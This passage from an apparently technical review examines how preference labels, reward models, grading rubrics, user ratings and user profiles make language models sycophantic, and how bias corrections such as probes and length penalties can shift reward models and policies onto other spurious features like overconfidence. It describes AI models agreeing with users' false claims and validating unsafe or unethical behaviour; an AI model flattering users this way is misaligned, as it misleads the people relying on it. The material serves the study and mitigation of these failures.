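The theorems also treat every prompt separately, whereas a real reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. Annotators may rightly prefer agreement when the user is correct. A reward model that doesn't distinguish correct user claims from incorrect ones could then score agreement higher on every prompt, including those where annotators would have chosen the correction.

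Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour a false answer. Annotators may like the more supportive response even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture that labels from people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent judges, but they did not test this.

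### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common reward tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues released. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In another type of prompt, the user challenges the model's first answer. A language model answered each prompt 64 times when instructed to support the user's view and 64 times when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

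The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer.

Shapira and colleagues next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model, which had not been instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts with positive tilt and less common on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before it. This result is weaker evidence for the theory because the paper doesn't report the tilt of the reward used in that training.

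The best-of-N test shows that tilt measured on one model's answers predicts selection among another model's answers, but not that human labels caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. For example, a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores might score a confident endorsement above a careful correction.

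The choice of prompts adds some doubt about the 30–40% figure. One of the paper's templates has the user suggest the correct answer, and one of its example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour. If the count included such prompts, the figure includes some tilt unrelated to false beliefs. It also includes every positive gap, however small.

### Agreement in three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined the labels themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They argue that a test of sycophancy has to consider whether the user's claim deserves agreement. In one of their examples, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. A sycophantic answer would be that other tenants should know what they are getting into. A better answer would offer sympathy but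 distinguish an honest review, which is legitimate, from fake ones.

An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed how well the evidence supports each of a user's claims, then placed each response on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It graded 41,783 examples containing at least one claim. The table compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. The gap is the first column of percentages minus the third.

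| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreeable answers weak, but the gaps are small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A similar preference for longer answers was enough to make Singhal and colleagues' reward models rely heavily on length, so a reward model could also learn to favour agreeable answers.

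Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. To isolate sycophancy, we can use the study's counts of pairs in which only one answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The study also counted pairs in which only one answer wrongly challenged the user.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
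|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately | 15.2% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| How often people chose that answer | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Pairs in which only one answer wrongly challenged the user | 14.4% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| How often people chose that answer | 41% | 26% | 39% |

The pairs in the first row are close to the mixed pairs in Shapira and colleagues' theorems. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people chose the sycophantic answer somewhat more often than not, and with at least 2,500 such pairs in each dataset, this is unlikely to be chance. A Bradley-Terry model with no other information would give inappropriate agreement a reward 0.32 higher in HH-RLHF and 0.21 higher in Chatbot Arena. At $\beta = 0.1$, these differences would multiply the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 24 and 8. But the answers also differed in other ways, such as length and which model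 wrote them, so people may have preferred them for reasons other than sycophancy.

Chatbot Arena voters reacted much more strongly to the opposite mistake, choosing an answer that wrongly challenged them only 26% of the time. That preference is reasonable, but it could still teach a reward model to penalise contradiction in general if the model can't distinguish mistaken challenges from justified ones.

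The datasets differ most on difficult claims. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Users who seemed to want validation generally chose agreeable answers more often. When Chatbot Arena users were wrong but had invited criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5 points).

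The study reports every category with more than 100 comparisons. In the smallest of these, the margin of error would be around 14 points, so a result like Community Alignment's −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero, but Chatbot Arena's +23.4 would still be clearly positive.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' roles explain some of the differences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators are asked to think about values. How the answers were generated also matters, because one model wrote all the answers in each Community Alignment set. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, so the labels could reveal little about agreement. Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that judging answers to one's own prompt is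 enough to cause the bias.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test responses. All 24 of its errors were false alarms, and the researchers had discussed disputed cases before settling their labels. On the preference data, two other AI graders matched its verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, only 54% and 61% of the time. All three graders found a positive gap in every dataset. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the gaps, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger than measured.

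Cheng, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for *social sycophancy*, the excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the study found this behavior significantly more often in preferred than in rejected responses in four datasets, but the differences were small.

### Small averages and large tilts

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the idea that annotators generally prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences that reward models learn. Both can be true, because the first conclusion is about an average over many conversations and the second is about individual prompts.

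In a hypothetical set of prompts that all contain false beliefs, annotators choose agreement over correction 70% of the time on 35% of the prompts, and 40% of the time on the rest. Overall, they choose agreement in 50.5% of comparisons, only 1 percentage point more often than correction. But if the reward matches these choices and the base policy agrees with the user 20% of the time on every prompt, optimising with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the policy agree almost always on the first group and almost never on the second. The overall rate of sycophancy rises from 20% to 35%.

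The result depends on how often the policy agreed with users before optimisation. If it had started at 50%, the same optimisation would have reduced sycophancy to 36%. Knowing that 30–40% of prompts have positive tilt is therefore not enough to determine whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall. The dependence on the starting rate may also help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy increase under optimisation while others decreased.

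Neither study shows how reward models learn to favour sycophancy from preference labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited labels without training a model on them, and Shapira and colleagues measured reward models without tracing their bias towards agreement to particular labels. Annotators may have favoured sycophancy on some prompts. Or, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, reward models may have extended a sensible preference for warranted agreement to users who were wrong. A developer could test the second possibility by training a reward model only on pairs where the user's claim is valid, then measuring how much it favours agreement when the claim is false.

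The remedy for sycophancy depends on its cause. If annotators favour sycophancy, a developer needs different annotators or instructions. If the reward model is overgeneralising, she needs more examples in which the user is wrong and the annotator chooses the correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend broadening the annotator pool and rebalancing the data according to whether users' claims are valid.

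### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the prompt, often right after they read the answer. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about such labels is right, these ratings should be especially likely to favour agreement. OpenAI added these ratings to the reward used to train its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and soon withdrew the update because it was sycophantic.

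OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the first, according to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals. In the second, it tentatively blamed a weakened main reward signal.

A simple calculation shows how either could tip a model into sycophancy. If the total reward is $r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{user}}$, where $w$ is the weight on user ratings, then the tilts add up in the same way:

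$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{main}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{user}}.$$

If the main reward has a tilt of −0.2 and the user ratings have a tilt of +0.5, the total is −0.05 with $w = 0.3$ and +0.05 with $w = 0.5$. This modest change in weight turns a reward that slightly discourages sycophancy into one that slightly encourages it, and optimisation can then amplify the difference. Weakening the main signal has the same effect as increasing $w$. A developer who tests each change separately could miss the change in sign.

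These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Some independent evidence suggests that users reward flattery. In a study of advice about personal relationships, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that AI systems validate users' actions more often than people do, even when the behaviour is unsafe or unethical. According to a summary by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that work also found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice. If so, collecting more user ratings will give a developer a more precise estimate of a preference she may not want to satisfy.

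### Rubrics and training for warmth

AI judges can introduce sycophancy without any human choosing a flattering answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some AI judges pick sycophantic rewrites far more often than people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether the written criteria a judge follows can also introduce sycophancy.

They started from a catalogue of values that other researchers had observed in 308,210 real conversations with AI. They used AI judges to help pick 20 values that seemed especially likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each. The instruction didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewards responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewards its opposite, for example bluntness instead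 of courtesy.

The researchers used each rubric to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 5. GRPO compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing by $s$ makes small score differences count as much as large ones. If seven responses receive the same score and the eighth scores higher, its $\hat A_i$ is 2.65 whether it leads by 1 point or by 4. A rubric that only slightly favours validation can therefore steer training when the responses are otherwise equally good.

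After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested every model on about 3,300 messages that tempt a chatbot to endorse a claim it should question. Models trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, versus 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral judge did so 37.89% of the time, so emphasising a value added about 2 points and rewarding its opposite removed about 1.

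The difference was positive for all 20 values, which would happen about once in a million times if the rubrics had no effect. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, without levelling off.

Some rubrics come close to explicitly rewarding sycophancy, such as the one for user compliance, which favours responses that "never push back or express disagreement". Given such criteria, an increase of 2 points over the neutral judge is small, although longer training might have increased it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as realistic expectations. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a typical rubric does.

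Training a language model to be warm may be enough to make it sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that such training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Warmth and agreement often occur together in human conversation, so a model that learns to produce more of one may produce more of the other. The covariance formula predicts the same kind of side effect whenever the base policy's warmer answers also tend to agree more. A developer who wants a friendly chatbot would then have to check separately whether it still corrects people.

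### User profiles and conversation history

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many chatbots now place a summary of information about the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. They used 3,298 messages like those in the rubric experiment, each written for one of 953 fictional users.

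Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, from about 22% to 29%. The increase across models ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user had little effect, so the increase depended on the profile's content.

Conversation history had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens of personal conversation raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation belonged to someone else. The same amount of unrelated maths and science lowered it by 1.45 points. The profile added only 3.87 points when the science text came between it and the message, and only 1.82 when the user's own conversation did. The intervening text may have made the profile less prominent, and the user's conversation may have contained much of the same information.

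How the user asked mattered more than the profile. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to criticism and 14.0% of the time with those who welcomed it.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of profiles. Claude wrote each message around a trait of the fictional user, such as expertise in one field that the user extends to another. A matching profile confirms that expertise, which may make the claim look better supported than it is. Real profiles are usually less complete and less relevant to the question. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work on real users' conversations by Jain, Park and colleagues, which also found that agreement often increases when a model receives a memory profile or more of the conversation. Because none of the messages in the experiment contained a valid claim, it can't show whether profiles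 also stop models from challenging users who are right.

Personal context also has benefits. A chatbot given a student's family income can suggest the Pell Grant, which it might otherwise leave out. The same profile may also indicate what she would like to hear about her admission essay. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement.

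## What happens when one spurious feature is removed

Summarising a user's profile differently may make a finished chatbot less sycophantic, but it doesn't change the reward. A developer can change the reward by modifying the preference data, the reward model or the objective that the policy maximises, while keeping a single score per response. Most such remedies target one feature at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one feature from the reward can push the policy towards another, and that the usual tests of reward models can't detect this.

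### Retraining on rewritten pairs

After finding that reward models favour jargon and vagueness more than people do, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with new training pairs. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. In a new pair for jargon, for example, the chosen response uses plain words and the rejected one is full of technical terms. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to normal, then fine-tuned the reward models on the mixture.

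On average across the five features, the retrained models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people favoured the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The researchers didn't train a policy against the retrained models, so these results cover only the reward models.

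Training reward models to reject a feature reduced their disagreement with people by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but increased it by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. The models had not overvalued structure or sycophancy to begin with, so training them to reject these features moved them further from people's choices.

The new pairs themselves encourage overcorrection because the response with the feature loses in every one, so none of them would keep the penalty from becoming too large.

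Ties could provide a limit. Suppose the developer pairs two versions of the same response, one with more jargon, and records that they are equally good. If $d$ is the lead of the plainer version, counting the tie as half a win for each gives a loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. The reward model then learns to ignore jargon instead of penalising it. Developers who drop ties before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, lose this information. But a tie is the right label only where the feature makes no difference. If 80% of people prefer a recipe with numbered steps, recording a tie would erase a preference worth keeping.

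A developer can also weaken the link between surface features and labels without naming any feature. Lamparth and colleagues discuss a method called RRM, which pairs a prompt with responses to other prompts and labels those responses as losers. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question loses just as a short one does, so length and formatting don't predict the label in these pairs. The proof that RRM removes the influence of such features assumes a particular causal structure and that an answer to another prompt is always worse. Off-topic answers are also easy to recognise, so these pairs may teach the model to judge relevance but do little to help with the harder task of comparing two relevant answers of different lengths.

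### Removing a direction inside the reward model

ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model to produce separate scores for length and quality, so that the developer can optimise the policy against the quality score alone. A broader version divides the reward model's internal representation into one part for quality and another for everything else, and computes the score from the quality part only. Both designs rely on training to separate quality from the unwanted feature, which is difficult for the reasons Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give. If good answers are usually long, a quality score that must be unrelated to length may miss some of what makes those answers good.

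Fein and colleagues leave the training alone and edit the finished reward model. Just before it computes a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collected these lists for two sets of texts that differ in one feature, such as verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that they call a *probe*. They then subtract some or all of $h$'s component along that direction:

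$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the component disappears completely. If the final layer computes the score as $v \cdot h$, for some list of weights $v$, then the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(v \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

The correction subtracts a multiple of $p \cdot h$, the model's internal measure of the feature. It needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

Fein and colleagues tested this on the same five reward models in which they had measured the biases. Correcting for length narrowed the reward gap between concise and verbose maths solutions, whether the model had favoured verbosity or penalised it. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. Correcting for hedging made the reward models better at preferring the direct version of an answer on questions where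 they had ranked the correct answer first, and the hedged version where they had not.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correction with the length probe and stayed at 70.1% with the uncertainty probe. The paper tests only whether any loss is smaller than 5 percentage points, which is generous because about 5 points separate the top five reward models on the leaderboard.

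The researchers also used the corrected rewards to pick the best of 64 responses. With the length probe, average accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general requests, the selected answers won more length-adjusted comparisons with four of the five reward models. Unlike rankings of fixed pairs, these measurements concern the responses a user would receive, but the researchers did not train a policy.

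The right strength, $\alpha$, depends on the model. In another test, they added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred level of confidence tracked its own accuracy. For a reward model built on Qwen, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$ and fell to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$. For two built on Llama, $\alpha = 0.5$ maintained or raised the correlation, while $\alpha = 1$ reduced it from 0.27 to 0.10 in one and from 0.35 to 0.13 in the other. In those two models, the direction for stated confidence evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

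The method did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement didn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. One explanation is that agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. A direction that represents agreement alone doesn't distinguish between users who are right and users who are wrong, so removing it affects both cases. Fein and colleagues expect the preference for particular models' writing styles to be hard to remove too, because it is difficult to separate from content and varies between prompts.

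### Penalties in the objective

A developer can leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from its score during optimisation. For length, the policy might maximise $r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \text{length}(y)$. This is easy to add, but the developer has to choose $\lambda$, and the same penalty per word then applies whether the user asks for the capital of France or a detailed travel plan.

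For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making it more common. Take a prompt containing a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting $\lambda A(x,y)$ from the reward multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. With $p$ for the base policy's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and other responses, the odds of agreement after optimisation become

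$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}.$$

These equal the base policy's odds when the last two factors cancel. If optimisation would have reduced agreement anyway, no penalty is necessary. The minimal penalty is therefore

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the simplest case, all agreeing responses have reward $r_1$ and all the others have $r_0$. The formula then reduces to $\lambda^* = r_1 - r_0$, so the penalty exactly removes the reward gap.

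When rewards vary within each group, the average gap can wrongly suggest that no penalty is needed. In the earlier example of mild and fawning answers, agreeing answers scored 0.09 lower than corrections on average. Optimising with $\beta = 0.1$ still raised agreement from 50% to 98%, because the mild answers scored 0.41 higher than the corrections. The formula gives a penalty of 0.39, which keeps agreement at 50%.

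Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this penalty gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original optimum. The relative probabilities of any two agreeing responses stay the same, as do those of any two corrections. The guarantee covers only the increase in agreement caused by optimisation, so a base policy that is already sycophantic will remain so.

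They have not tested the minimal penalty in training. They report that, in earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result supports penalties of this type, but it doesn't show that the minimal penalty preserves more of the policy's gains from training than a cruder penalty does.

Applying the penalty also requires knowing which prompts contain false beliefs and detecting agreement reliably, even when it is only implied. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they propose one penalty value for all prompts that holds sycophancy steady on average. Sycophancy could still rise on some prompts as long as it fell on others.

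### How removing a length bonus can raise confidence

Several of these remedies estimate how much a reward depends on a feature and subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues describe this step in a general form. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features of a response, such as its length and how confident it sounds. The *audit distribution* is the fixed collection of responses on which the developer tests the reward model. On those responses, she finds the weights $g_1, \dots, g_K$ that best predict the reward:

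$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}\Big[\big(r - \textstyle\sum_k g_k\phi_k\big)^2\Big].$$

To remove feature $i$, she subtracts its part of the prediction:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

By construction, if she repeats the regression on the audit distribution with the corrected reward, the weight on feature $i$ is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged.

The *policy-induced distribution* consists of the responses that the optimised policy writes, and the effects there depend on which features go together in the base policy. Suppose that length, confidence and accuracy each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the base policy's responses and jointly follow a normal distribution. The reward is

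$$r = 0.5\,(\text{length}) + 0.2\,(\text{confidence}) + 1.0\,(\text{accuracy}),$$

but only accuracy makes a response better. Longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.4, because caveats take up words. They also tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3. Confidence and accuracy are unrelated.

For a linear reward like this one, the optimal policy changes the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the average confidence is

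$$0.2 + (-0.4)(0.5) = 0.$$

The reward gives confidence a direct weight of 0.2, but the length bonus indirectly discourages confidence and happens to cancel that effect. If the developer removes the length bonus, average length falls by 0.5 standard deviations, as she intended. But average confidence rises from 0 to 0.2, even though its weight in the reward hasn't changed, and average accuracy falls from 1.15 to 1.00.

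Lamparth and colleagues classify such results by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward with the one optimised against the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. If quality improves and no other spurious feature changes, the correction succeeded. If quality improves but another spurious feature changes, they call the result a contaminated success. If another spurious feature changes and quality falls or stays the same, the result is *reward bias substitution*. If quality falls and no other spurious feature changes, the developer has overcorrected. In the remaining case, neither quality nor any other spurious feature changes.

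Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, which a smaller correction fixes. Or the feature may be partly useful, as length is when a question needs a full explanation. In that case, a smaller correction usually can't recover everything that was lost.

### Why benchmark scores can't reveal the outcome

In the next table, only the base policy varies. The reward, the correction and the audit responses are the same as in the example. The last two numerical columns show how the correction changes the optimised policy.

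| Length and confidence in the base policy | Length and accuracy in the base policy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correlation 0 | correlation −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | success |
| correlation −0.4 | correlation −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.15 | contaminated success |
| correlation −0.4 | correlation +0.3 | +0.20 | −0.15 | substitution |
| correlation 0 | correlation +0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | overcorrection |

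Ranking accuracy, win rates, the regression weights and any other score based only on the audit responses are the same in all four rows. Even knowing the true quality of every audit response wouldn't help tell the rows apart. Lamparth and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a construction of this kind.

The proof is short because a score computed without the base policy's responses cannot depend on which features occur together in them. The theorem matters because benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 test reward models on a fixed set of responses. A developer who instead audited the base policy's own responses, and knew their true quality, could estimate what the optimal policy would do with the covariance formula from the discussion of optimisation. Under strong optimisation, however, that policy's behaviour would depend on rare high-scoring responses that her sample might not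 contain.

Benchmarks that record only which response scores higher also miss changes in the size of the rewards. If the three features are uncorrelated in the audit responses, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the reward from 1.14 to 1.02. If the developer then rescales the reward to its old standard deviation, she multiplies the remaining weights by 1.11, which has the same effect on the policy as lowering $\beta$ by about 10%. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of any pair, but it makes the optimised policy put more weight on both confidence and accuracy.

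The result of a correction also depends on whose choices the developer uses for the audit. Lamparth and colleagues cite work on Inverse Constitutional AI in which a principle preferring neutrality to information matches 58.0% of the relevant human choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. A correction that suits one dataset may therefore be wrong for the other.

An audit of a correction for length bias can mislead. One existing method estimates the overall relationship between length and reward with a smooth curve and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Across the pooled responses to all prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the method appeared to remove nearly all of the length bias.

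But best-of-N and reinforcement learning choose between responses to the same prompt. When the correlation was calculated within each prompt, all four of the newer reward models had become biased against length, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On maths problems, the same four had a larger bias in favour of length than before. The correction had removed a pooled correlation that partly reflected differences between prompts, because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to get higher rewards.

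The effects on the selected answers were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell with two reward models and rose with two others, and accuracy on maths problems dropped by 3.6 points with one. The probe of Fein and colleagues did better in these tests, improving results with four of the five reward models. The two papers share lead authors, so the comparison isn't independent.

### A length penalty in real training

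To see whether substitution occurs in reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\cdot\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

They compared $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value, and used $\beta = 0.02$ and 600 training steps throughout. At $\lambda = 8$, a response lost 8 points for every extra 100 tokens.

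As the penalty increased from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, but didn't change on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The AUROC, which is the probability that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. How often the model flipped its answers out of sycophancy didn't change significantly.

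After reinforcement learning without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. There is strong evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence of how. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, so most of the damage may have come directly from brevity. A model that must answer briefly may leave out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. This would affect multiple-choice questions less, since they only require choosing an option.

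The researchers also chose the penalties in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model over-rewarded length. A penalty of 8 may have more than offset that bias and rewarded brevity for its own sake, in which case part of the result is due to overcorrection. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a policy both less accurate and more confident, but it tested only one small policy and one reward model, so it can't show how often this happens.

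Overconfidence is a plausible side effect of length penalties in general, because they discourage caveats that many reward models already penalise.

Length penalties might also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that an AI judge classed as endorsing the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). That is about 30 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. With $\lambda = 8$, the endorsing response would score about 2.5 points higher because of its length alone.

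This is a correlation in the models' ordinary responses. When the researchers asked the models for a separate yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable link between the verdict and response length. The length penalty in the training experiment didn't make the model flip its answers more often, but changing a factual answer is different from endorsing someone's behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that a length penalty increases such endorsement.

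### Testing a remedy on the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of the five, including the probe of Fein and colleagues, that finding comes from the new tests described above. Another twelve reported better quality in an optimised policy or selected responses but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of optimised responses. None of the 30 measured confidence in an optimised policy's responses.

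Improved quality is good evidence that a remedy helped overall, even if another feature also changed. The survey doesn't show that these methods failed, but a developer who trains in several rounds may have to deal with that other feature in the next round.

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing remedies on the responses that matter. The developer optimises one policy $\pi$ against the original reward and another, $\pi'$, against the corrected reward. For each spurious feature $\phi_j$ that she didn't target, and for true quality $R$, she measures

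$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R].$$

They prove that these quantities are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which follows almost immediately from how they define the outcomes: by the signs of $\Delta J$ and by whether any $\Delta_j$ differs from zero. With a finite sample, the developer also has to decide how large a difference must be to count as real.

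A researcher can test the correction with best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it often applies less optimisation pressure than full training, so a good result doesn't guarantee the same from reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and reporting how much the correction changed the scale of the reward. They also recommend testing at least two base policies from different model families, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.

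Measuring $\Delta J$ requires an independent way to judge quality. Factual questions and maths have one, but developers mostly use learned rewards where none exists. If an AI judge is used to measure quality, its own biases can hide a substitution. For example, a judge biased towards confident answers might score an increase in confidence as an improvement. Averages can also hide a change, because a policy that becomes overconfident on medical questions and too hesitant on history may have the same average confidence as before.

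The most basic limit is that someone must name a feature before anyone can track it. A developer who finds no change in length, confidence or sycophancy has ruled out substitution onto those features only, and the same is true if she corrects several features at once. For example, she would have had no reason to count mentions of goblins before OpenAI's users noticed them. A method like that of Movva and colleagues could suggest more features to track by comparing responses written before and after a correction, but it would also miss differences that its embeddings don't capture.

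## Rewards that keep more than one number

The remedies discussed so far still give each response one score. A developer can instead keep several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and combine them only when choosing between responses.

Suppose answer A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, while answer B scores 5 and 8. If honesty has weight $w$ and helpfulness has the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

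$$A:\ 9(1-w) + 4w = 9 - 5w, \qquad B:\ 5(1-w) + 8w = 5 + 3w.$$
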